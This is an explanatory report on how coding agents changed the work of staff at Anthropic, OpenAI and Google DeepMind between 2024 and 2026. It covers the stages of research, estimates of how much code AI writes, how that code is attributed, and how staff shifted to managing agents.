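# How coding agents have changed the work of AI lab staff, 2024–2026

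## What work goes into building an AI model, and who did it before coding agents?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Leading AI developers, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began using these agents in their own work in 2025, and by late 2026 agents wrote most of their code. Until then, the people who build AI models spent much of their working time writing code. They also did other work, and how much agents change the job depends on what that work is.

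A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program running on thousands of chips adjusts the weights, first until the model predicts text well and then until it follows instructions and solves problems. Staff write the programs that prepare the data, carry out the training and test the result, rather than coding the model's behaviour line by line. They also run experiments to learn which changes to those programs give a better model. This work is called AI research and development, or AI R&D.

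### The stages of a research project

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI and described their work, in *Automation of AI R&D*, as a loop. They form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the outcome and start again, reading other people's work and talking to colleagues along the way. Both Owen and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) count writing code as part of designing an experiment. Epoch AI's newer *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Separating design from building is useful because an AI system could take over the coding without taking over experiment design in the narrow sense, which means deciding which test to run, with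 what comparison and what measure.

One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month building versions of "sparse attention". A simplified example of such a project, with invented numbers, goes through every stage.

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or a piece of one) to the other tokens in a text. A text of *n* tokens has *n*² pairs, so 10,000 tokens require 100 million comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. If each token is compared with 500 others, the 10,000-token text needs 5 million comparisons, a twentieth as many.

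The project begins with proposing and ranking ideas. Someone has to judge that reducing the compute that attention uses is worth more to the lab than, say, cleaner training data. Then someone has to make the narrower choice of whether each token should attend to its 500 nearest neighbours, or to 400 near ones and 100 scattered through the text. Owen's interviewees made the same distinction between high-level planning, which sets the direction, and detailed planning, which turns it into a list of things to try.

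Next the team designs the experiment. It might train two small models on the same data, one with full attention and one with sparse attention, and compare their speed and their accuracy on questions whose answers lie far back in a long document. It should also decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up for more speed. One interviewee said a good experiment has two distinct possible outcomes, each supporting a different hypothesis.

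Then someone writes the code, which Owen divided into three kinds of work. Prototype engineering produces a first version that runs. Performance engineering makes it fast, which is a separate problem because a method that needs fewer comparisons on paper can still run slowly if it suits the chips badly. Debugging finds and fixes faults, and one researcher expected about five rounds of it for a fairly complex method. The worst bugs raise no error message, so the program finishes but produces the wrong numbers.

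Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program. At large scale, staff also have to divide the work among many machines, reserve time on them, and watch for failures. Epoch AI counts both catching problems during a run and getting the run back on track as monitoring. The interviewee who worked on sparse attention kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and their time slots, while people who ran only small experiments barely mentioned this stage.

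Suppose the sparse model turns out twice as fast and equally accurate on short texts, but worse on long ones. Researchers then have to work out whether the method has reached its limit, the code has a bug, or the difference is due to chance. They read through the failed answers, guess the cause and test that guess, which starts a smaller round of the same work within the first. Then they report to colleagues, and somebody decides whether sparse attention goes into the next large model.

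### Research, engineering and seniority

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work broadly into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Job titles follow the same division. In the example, a research scientist would choose the pattern of attention and a research engineer would make it run fast.

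Research and engineering jobs overlapped more than their titles suggested. One of Owen's interviewees said that most AI jobs combined the two whatever the title, and that people who did no engineering were almost always managing people who did. In *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)*, a job advert from before coding agents, Anthropic told applicants, "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research". OpenAI's *Research Engineer* advert asked recruits to work on large-scale systems, write bug-free machine learning code and contribute to the science behind the algorithms. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a guide to the two jobs, attributes the different titles mainly to bureaucracy. It notes that scientists and engineers contributed equally to "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper behind the attention design that nearly all language models now use. The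 adverts show what the companies wanted from recruits, but not how much time staff spent on research or engineering. The overlap has continued since agents arrived. In 2026, OpenAI recruited for three jobs in a single advert, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*.

The work also varies with seniority. Anthropic describes a ladder that its staff climb as they gain experience. At the bottom, a person carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button. Higher up, the person receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people choose the problem, for example by deciding what the team should build next quarter. In the sparse attention project, a newcomer might fix a crash on long texts, a more experienced colleague might take on "make attention cheaper without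 losing accuracy", and a team lead would decide whether long texts are worth the effort. Work at the top of the ladder requires what researchers call research taste, meaning judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Owen found that senior interviewees spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others, but he still called engineering central to their work in his shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024).

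### How staff divided their time before agents

The evidence on this work is thin and comes from interviews. Three of Owen's eight interviewees worked or had recently worked at large industry labs; the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this took little time. All eight said engineering and debugging took a lot of time.

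A few researchers gave numerical estimates. The researcher who had worked on sparse attention said that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated that debugging made up about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging. A third thought the same experiment-running agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". These are offhand estimates, and the first two are shares of different totals. Owen recommended measuring time properly, for example with screen recordings. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues were still urging companies to start tracking how researchers spend their hours.

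How much coding time slowed an experiment also depended on the experiment's size. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that coding time usually limited small experiments, while computing power and running time were the main limits on large ones. Faster coding would therefore have helped a researcher testing twenty variants of attention on a small model far more than one waiting for a single large run.

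Better numbers exist for ordinary software developers. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 about their previous working week.

| Activity | Actual share of the week | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and meetings | about 12% | lower |
| Coding | about 11% | about 20% |
| Debugging | about 9% | lower |
| Designing new systems | about 6% | about 15% |
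| Code review | about 5% | higher |

Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, which took place during a company-wide security push and covered Microsoft's product teams rather than an AI lab. The 11% figure also uses a narrow definition of coding, since Kumar and colleagues listed debugging, refactoring (tidying existing code) and writing tests as separate activities. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares this result with another study's, which put coding at more than 60% of developers' time, including debugging and refactoring. Any estimate of the value of faster coding starts from a figure like these, and the definition of coding alone can change that figure by a factor of five.

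### From copied snippets to coding agents

Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines while a person types. A chatbot writes longer pieces of code on request, but the person still has to paste the code into the right file, run it, and copy any error message back into the chat. A coding agent does these steps itself. The model uses tools to open files, edit them and run commands, and it receives the output of each command before producing the next step. For sparse attention, a researcher would write a specification, which states what to build or test and what counts as success. It might say to replace the attention code in a model, train the model briefly, and keep accuracy within one point of the original. The agent then finds the relevant files, rewrites them and starts a run. If the run crashes, the agent reads the crash report and tries again.

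The tools changed quickly:

- 2023–2024: Anthropic's staff used chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their text editors.
- February 2025: Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, an agent that works from the command line and can edit files and run tests.
- August 2025 onward: agents spread beyond programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers inside the company who used its agent, Codex, grew twelvefold from that month.
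- January to August 2026: the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, went from modest use to daily use, at more than $600 a day in public prices.
- Mid-2026: agents worked for hours at a time and handed parts of the job to other agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes lab staff delegating core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some of them delegating all their coding.

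This became possible because models could complete longer tasks. Measured by the time a person would need, the length of task they could complete rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by spring 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, and 5.7 by November. It also cites Anthropic's count of roughly 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. The ratios measure how heavily staff use agents, not how much the agents achieve, because an hour of running time is not the same as an hour of a researcher's work.

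Six of the eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 mostly expected better assistance over the following five years, without full automation of any significant task. Two expected agents to implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions within that time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

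### What a fixed number of people can produce

A lab with spare chips can start another thousand agents in an afternoon, but it cannot hire a thousand experienced researchers that quickly. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research goals, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, halt or release a model. If people remain necessary for this work and their number stays fixed, a lab's output depends on how they spend their time.

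Suppose the sparse attention project takes one person 20 working days: 2 for choosing the idea and designing the test, 12 for writing and debugging code, 2 for tending the runs and 4 for analysis. If an agent cuts the coding to one day of instructing and checking, the project takes 9 days, and the same person can complete about 2.2 times as many projects. Even if the coding took no time, the figure would rise only to 2.5. Any further gain has to come from shortening the other 8 days. OpenAI expects the same pattern in practice, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. The constraint is tighter when different teams handle different stages, because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, the process runs only as fast as its slowest stage.

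The sum assumes that coding days contain only coding. One of Owen's interviewees doubted this, arguing that when the work is new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it involves is part of doing the research well, and helps later when something goes wrong. If they are right, some of the 11 saved days would be spent on extra analysis. By contrast, Anthropic argues that even if its models never acquire good research taste, people who spend most of their time setting direction can each steer far more work than before, including work that nobody would otherwise have done. More experiments also need more chips, and one of Forethought's interviewees said in 2024 that experiments were already waiting for them.

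## How much of the labs' code do agents now write?

At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. Google DeepMind also reports that AI writes most of its production code. Each of these figures is a code share, the fraction of a lab's code that the lab or an outside estimator attributes to AI. They are hard to compare because each covers a different kind of code.

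### Code share by lab

The narrowest figures cover merged code, meaning code accepted into a company's shared codebase. Anthropic put Claude's share of the lines merged to production at more than 80% in May 2026. Its leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, for all the code that staff produce, including scripts and experiments. If a researcher asks an agent for a 60-line script to draw one chart and then deletes the script, those lines count toward the broader figure but not the merged one.

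A dispute in October 2025 was largely about which code to count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90% of the code for most of the company's teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Earlier that year he had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and he now called this "absolutely true" of Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the share of merged lines at about 50% across the company, with 90% on only a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once.

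By January 2026, some staff had stopped writing code by hand. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said on X that he no longer made even small edits himself, and he said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, Anthropic measured a lower figure for Claude's share of merged lines, but its method misses some of Claude's work.

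The September figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic does not define "contribution" there. The word could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes, so part of the rise since May may come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

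Evidence from other labs is less detailed. Fortune also reported that Roon, a pseudonymous X user associated with OpenAI, had largely given up manual coding, but that describes one person's work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's 2024 share was several times Anthropic's at about the same time, possibly because the companies differed in whether they counted accepted suggestions from autocomplete, which was already common.

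Ordinary companies are following the labs. DX, which measures software developers' productivity, found that AI's share of code in its survey rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026.

| Date | Company | AI's share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | more than 25% | new code | Pichai |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits | merged lines | Anthropic |
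| October 2025 | Anthropic | about 90% on most teams | not specified | Amodei |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | about 50% | merged lines, outside estimate | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | not specified | Cherny |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | 90% or more | all code, including scripts | Anthropic |
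| April–June 2026 | Companies surveyed by DX | 52% | developers' own estimates | DX |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | more than 90% | "contributions" | Montoro |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind | most | production code | Decrypt |

### How companies attribute code to AI

Finished code doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it, so a company needs another record of its origin. Many coding agents leave a marker on each change they submit. Amplifying (2026) counts these markers in public pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Claude Code's marker appeared on 7,700 pull requests a week in September 2025 and 1.9 million a week in late November 2026. On one recent day, it appeared on 17.5% of all new public pull requests.

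Counting markers can understate or overstate how much code AI wrote. Code pasted from a chatbot has no marker, and developers can delete markers, so some AI code goes uncounted. But one marker covers a whole pull request, even if a person wrote half of it. Some agents submit changes from their own accounts, which makes the changes easy to count but still doesn't show how much a person contributed.

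Code editors can instead log the lines that a model generates, but the log overstates AI's share if developers later discard or rewrite those lines. A third method is to survey developers, as DX does at more than 500 organisations, asking how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote (*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). Developers could guess too high or too low, and guessing probably gets harder when several agents work on the same change.

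Anthropic considers its figure for Claude's share of merged lines conservative. Its system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include files that other software generates. Suppose staff merge 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 860, other software generated 100, and people typed 40. If the system identifies only 800 of Claude's lines, the reported share is 80%, but Claude wrote about 96% of the 900 lines that came from either Claude or a person.

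Other errors inflate the share. An agent that moves 500 lines of human-written code to a new file may get credit for all 500, depending on how the system treats moved code. An agent also gets credit for a line even if a person told it exactly what to write.

### Code per engineer

Anthropic also tracks how much code each engineer merges per day. The amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when coding agents arrived. It rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

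| Period | Code per engineer, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1 |
| Late 2025 | about 2.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 8 |
| July–September 2026 | more than 45 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, and Anthropic repeated it in the amended version of 2 November, *S-1/A-1*. The figure jumped from 8 to 45 in one quarter, so Anthropic may have changed the measure.

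Both figures are daily amounts per engineer, and they appear to share a baseline. The prospectus compares the third quarter with 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's main account of the eightfold rise also uses 2024, though elsewhere in the same article Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes it to be 2021–2024. Output was flat until 2025, so it matters little whether the baseline is 2024 or 2021–2024. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so eight times that average would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

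The figure of 8 is based on merged lines, and the figure of 45 on the "volume" of code contributed to the codebase. Anthropic does not define "volume" further, so the numerators may differ.

A separate count suggests that most of the jump is real. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, and that a larger engineering team was not the cause. If the number of changes grew at a steady rate from April to September, the average for the third quarter would be about 6.4 times the average for the second, which is similar to the 5.6-fold rise from 8 to 45. The comparison is rough, because a change can contain one line or a thousand and agents may split work into smaller pieces than people do.

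The increase also made merging code Anthropic's biggest development bottleneck. In five months, a team of seven replaced Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, with its own system. Rojas reports that the bottleneck then moved to building and testing the software. Anthropic describes the demand for merging code as practically infinite and says that each bottleneck it removes leads to more code.

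Code output per engineer gives another check on Claude's share. Counting 2024 output as 1 unit per engineer, almost all of it typed by people, output in the third quarter of 2026 was 45 units. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 units, more than four times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to type four times as much as before while agents do most of the coding. Either Claude's true share is nearer 98%, which would leave about 1 unit for people, or the remainder includes a lot of automatically generated code and unidentified AI code. This assumes that "contributions" and "volume" cover the same code.

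An average per engineer also depends on whom a company counts as an engineer. Anthropic refers to "engineers" in its text but labels its chart "per person". When agents spread beyond programmers, as they did at OpenAI, more people without engineering jobs can merge code. Including their code but leaving them out of the headcount raises the average. Counting everyone who merges code could lower it, because occasional contributors add little.

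A few heavy users can also raise an average well above what most people produce. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports figures from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The median user generates about 700 lines a week, a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000, and the top 1% about 30,000 to 40,000. If 90 out of 100 developers generated 700 lines each, nine generated 9,000 and one generated 35,000, the average would be 1,790 lines, more than two and a half times the median. Anthropic describes its eightfold rise both as an average and as the output of the "typical" engineer, but these could be quite different numbers.

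Other companies report smaller increases. The investor Tunguz cites a threefold rise in committed code among Nvidia's 30,000 developers, with no increase in the rate of bugs. Navigara, which sells software for measuring engineers' output, studied a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It scores each merged change by its complexity, purpose and whether it has lasting value in the codebase, rather than counting lines. By this measure, average output per engineer rose 116% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Navigara also checked whether new contributors had distorted that result. Among the 418 engineers active in every quarter, output rose 98%. Navigara does not attribute the whole increase to AI, since engineers may also have worked longer hours.

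### Why 90% of the code is not 90% of the work

Suppose a researcher needs a tool for comparing the answers of two models. Without an agent, the project takes 40 hours:

- 9 hours to write 900 lines of routine code
- 10 hours to write 100 difficult lines that score the answers
- 21 hours to decide what to compare, run the tests, read the answers and discuss the results

An agent then writes the 900 routine lines. That is 90% of the code, but the agent has taken over 9 of the 40 hours, or about 23% of the work. If the researcher spends 3 hours instructing the agent and checking its code, the project takes 34 hours, 15% less than before.

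If the agent also writes 1,000 lines of extra tests and charts that the researcher would never have written by hand, its share rises to 95%, but the researcher saves no more time on the original project. Code share can also understate progress. If a later agent also reads and analyses the answers, far more of the work is automated, but the code share stays the same.

The amount of code has similar limits as a measure of productivity. If people write as much code as before and agents write 90% of the total, a company produces ten times as much code. Redwood Research argued that the productivity gain would be much smaller, because AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort. One reader objected that developers at good companies remain responsible for what they merge, so the argument would require the quality of merged code to have fallen sharply. Many Anthropic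 staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly equal by mid-2026, which supports the objection. But the average line can lose value without any fall in quality, because when code takes less effort to write, people start projects that were not previously worth doing.

Line counts can also rise because an agent writes longer code, such as 30 lines for a task a person would do in 10. Kwa's estimate of what the eightfold rise means for total output assumes that this does not happen. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

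Line counts can also miss valuable work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the single debugging setting responsible in about two hours. That search would normally take two or three days, though turning off such a setting may take only one line of code.

People outside the labs have little evidence for estimating how much value a given number of lines of code adds. The evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

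Epoch AI tried to measure code in hours of human work, using 7,524 changes merged into the public codebase of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change. In a small but growing share of cases, the code one person contributed in a day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Padding inflates this measure less than it inflates a line count, but a feature that nobody needs still counts for all the hours it would take to build. Codex is also a software product, and the code that researchers write for experiments may follow a different pattern.

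## What do lab staff say they do now instead of writing code?

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly describe their job as managing coding agents. They tell agents what to build or test, check the results, and keep many of the design decisions for themselves. Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff is the most detailed account of how this began. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and staff who spoke about their work in 2026 described a larger change.

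### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025.

The company posted the survey in several internal Slack channels and got 68 responses. It also chose 20 teams in research and product and messaged five to ten people on each, 207 in total, of whom 64 replied. It then interviewed the first 53 people who responded.

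Anthropic acknowledges that this method probably attracted people with strong views about Claude, good or bad. Its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, also begins with a space for the respondent's name, so staff were not anonymous when they told their employer how well its main product worked. Anthropic warns that some may have exaggerated the benefits.

The best models at the time of the study were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since released several stronger ones, so the study describes only how people worked in the first six months after Claude Code came out.

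### What staff delegated and what they kept

On a typical day, 55% of respondents used Claude to debug code, 42% to explain existing code, and 37% to build new features. They used it less often for high-level design and planning.

On average, respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Engineers said they usually went back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially when the task was complex or a mistake would be costly. The questionnaire did not define "fully delegate", so some people may have counted only work that needed no checking, and others may have included work that needed a quick look. The answer bands were also wide, so someone who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as someone who could delegate a fifth of their work.

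In the interviews, one common rule was to delegate work that is much easier to check than to do. A script that draws a chart fits this rule because a wrong chart often looks wrong. A change to how a training program selects its data fits it badly because a mistake there can easily go unnoticed.

People also handed over self-contained parts of larger projects, throwaway research code, and simple problems in systems they did not know well. They delegated some tasks because they found them boring. Respondents estimated that they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and one said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude.

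Some tasks were not worth delegating. One person rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand. Another described a "cold start problem", in which giving Claude the background it lacked on their team's code could take longer than making the change themselves.

Many people delegated harder tasks as they came to trust Claude. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now even for the daily commute. The engineer had started by asking Claude for code in SQL, a database language they did not know, while still writing their own Python.

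Some interviewees preferred to use Claude in their own field, where they could recognise mistakes, while others saved more time using it on work they knew less well. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a very talented junior engineer. Seeing what was wrong with it took experience, which some staff worried about losing as they wrote less code.

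People generally did the strategic thinking themselves and made the design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the company. One engineer kept "the high-level thinking and design" and delegated whatever else they could, from new features to debugging. Many called the boundary a "moving target" that shifted as models improved.

### New roles and work outside one's specialty

Many engineers in the study said they were moving from writing code to managing AI. One estimated that their work had shifted "70%+" toward reviewing and revising code rather than writing new code. There is no average to compare this with, because none of the survey's 24 questions covered how people divided their time between writing and reviewing.

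Some engineers already kept several copies of Claude running at once. One researcher had many copies try different approaches to the same problem. The researcher said having a very capable model was like having a million horses, rather than the faster car people tend to imagine, because it let them test many ideas side by side.

Staff also took on work outside their specialty, including some that nobody would otherwise have done. A back-end engineer, who normally works on the systems behind a product, built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude. When the designers were surprised, the engineer replied, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Another engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now take a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room giving feedback.

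The session records from August 2025 fit these accounts:

- The pre-training team, which works on the first stage of training Claude, used 54.6% of its sessions to build new features, and much of that work consisted of running extra experiments.
- The security team used 48.9% to understand code, mainly to find out how unfamiliar parts of the codebase affected security.
- The alignment and safety team used 7.5% for front-end development, often to make charts of its data.
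- Staff in non-technical jobs used 51.5% for debugging, such as fixing network problems, and 12.7% for data science.

OpenAI's staff have also taken on work outside their usual roles. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that engineering and coding made up more than a quarter of the work that people in its business functions did with Codex. In *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, a salesperson at Anthropic described using AI to build a dashboard that connected several work tools. It took three or four hours, and the salesperson said they could not have built it at all before.

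### What the session records add

Anthropic compared sessions from February and August 2025 to see whether people's behaviour matched what they said.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of agent actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns (messages from the person), average per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity on a scale of 1 to 5, average | 3.2 | 3.8 |
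| Share of sessions that involved building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of sessions that involved design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

An action is a step such as editing a file or running a command. On the complexity scale, 1 is a basic edit and 5 is work that would take an expert weeks or months. A typical task near 3.2 is fixing a Python import error, and a typical task near 3.8 is building a caching system, which stores results for reuse.

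These figures support the claim that people gave Claude harder tasks and interrupted it less within each session, but they do not show that people spent less time supervising it overall. Suppose an engineer ran 10 sessions a day in February and 16 in August. At 6.2 turns per session in February and 4.1 in August, the engineer's daily messages would have risen from 62 to about 66. That engineer could easily feel that managing Claude had become most of the job.

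The last two rows show shares of use. Anthropic sampled sessions in a way that lets it compare the mix of tasks in the two months but not the total amount of work. Design or planning rose from 1% of sessions in February to 9.9% in August. If staff ran 1,000 sessions in February, 10 of them involved design or planning. The August number would be 495 if staff ran 5,000 sessions that month, but only about 50 if they ran 500. A type of work can also lose share while it grows, as debugging would if it went from 300 of 1,000 sessions to 1,000 of 5,000.

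The rise in design and planning can be consistent with what interviewees said about keeping design for themselves, because an engineer can ask Claude for three possible designs and still make the choice. Anthropic suggests that the rise may have happened because Claude became better at complex tasks, or because teams started using Claude Code for different parts of their work.

OpenAI analysed its research organisation in a similar way a year later, measuring tokens rather than sessions. Between January and August 2026, its researchers used agents more for every kind of research activity, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up a very small share of the tokens agents produced. Counting tokens probably makes planning look smaller than it is, since a one-page plan can lead to thousands of lines of code. OpenAI also found that researchers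 still often had to step in. Over six months, they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### How staff described their work in 2026

Several accounts date the largest change to around December 2025. By that month, the average OpenAI engineer had moved most of their use of the company's AI tools from ChatGPT to Codex. In early February 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny said he had not written code in more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*). In May, Anthropic quoted an unnamed employee who had written no code for about five months.

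Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, gives an unusually full description of what engineers do instead of coding in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). A team of three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product under a rule that nobody could write code by hand. Engineers divided large goals into smaller pieces, described each piece to Codex, and let it write the code and propose the change. Codex reviewed its own work and asked other agents to review it too. People could read a change before it was merged, but the team did not require it.

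When an agent failed, the engineers rarely just told it to try again. They looked for what it lacked, such as a tool, a test or documentation, and had Codex add it to the codebase. For example, they gave agents access to the app's screens and logs so that the agents could reproduce bugs and confirm fixes themselves. The engineers also set priorities, turned users' comments into criteria for success, and judged the finished product.

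The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". It later wrote its standards into the codebase as fixed rules and had agents look for violations. People still reviewed the work, but most reviews took less than a minute.

Lopopolo's team chose its rule as an experiment and started from an empty codebase, which is easier than changing code written by people for people. The team was also building a software product, not training a model. Lopopolo warns against assuming the approach would work elsewhere without similar investment.

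Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, typed all his code himself, without even using autocomplete, until about a year before his March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he now has AI do experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, and gets them back after a weekend. He still would not let a model "take the reins and design the whole thing". He divided work with AI in 2026 much as Anthropic's interviewees had described doing in 2025, but he delegated much larger pieces of it.

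By autumn 2026, part of the work was managing the agents' demands on people. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers studied records of its whole workforce. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), these included calendars, Slack threads and data on agent use, and the researchers also interviewed 17 employees. Wilmers and colleagues found that people had turned to "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents were doing and monitoring the agents' processes. As 爱范儿 recounts, one engineer held a performance review for his team of agents to discuss where communication had gone wrong. Another had an AI assistant screen the requests that other AIs sent him.

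In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein connects these findings with research on automation in safety-critical industries since the 1980s. He notes that automation in those industries gave people different work, some of it new, rather than simply less work.

Agents have also changed the work of staff who maintain shared systems. Tang, who leads an infrastructure team at OpenAI, told the newsletter Every that anyone at the company can now build an app that depends on its shared data systems. If the app fails, her team has to deal with it. "We become the catch-all," she said. Engineers at OpenAI now do most of their work in the Codex app, where they review code, tests and fixes that agents have written.

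Google DeepMind's leaders have said more about what agents do than about how its researchers' workdays have changed. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said on the company's podcast that agents control part of its computing power and use it to run experiments for the next model. *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agents plan and evaluate these experiments themselves, which implies that some researchers now supervise a series of experiments rather than set up each one. But *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or which experiments they run.

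### Claims about other people's work

Some widely quoted statements are about colleagues or the whole industry rather than the speaker's own work. In February 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that several of the company's best engineers had told him their jobs had fundamentally changed since December. They had used Codex for small tests before then, but now it wrote essentially all their code and did much of their debugging, according to gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026), a blog summary of his post. This agrees with the first-hand accounts, but Brockman chose whom to quote and described the company's top engineers rather than typical ones.

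Pachocki also said in his March interview that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff now manage a group of Codex agents instead (Hvylya, *Nobody really edits code anymore*). He knows the company well, but he was generalising about thousands of people, so this is weaker evidence than his description of his own habits.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described engineers who leave an agent running for hours, review its reports, pick what works and feed it back to the agent. According to ShiftMag's *OpenAI Shares How They’re Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads*, teams in weekly analytics meetings give a question to Codex instead of a colleague and have the answer about twenty minutes later. These descriptions are specific, but they also advertise OpenAI's product.

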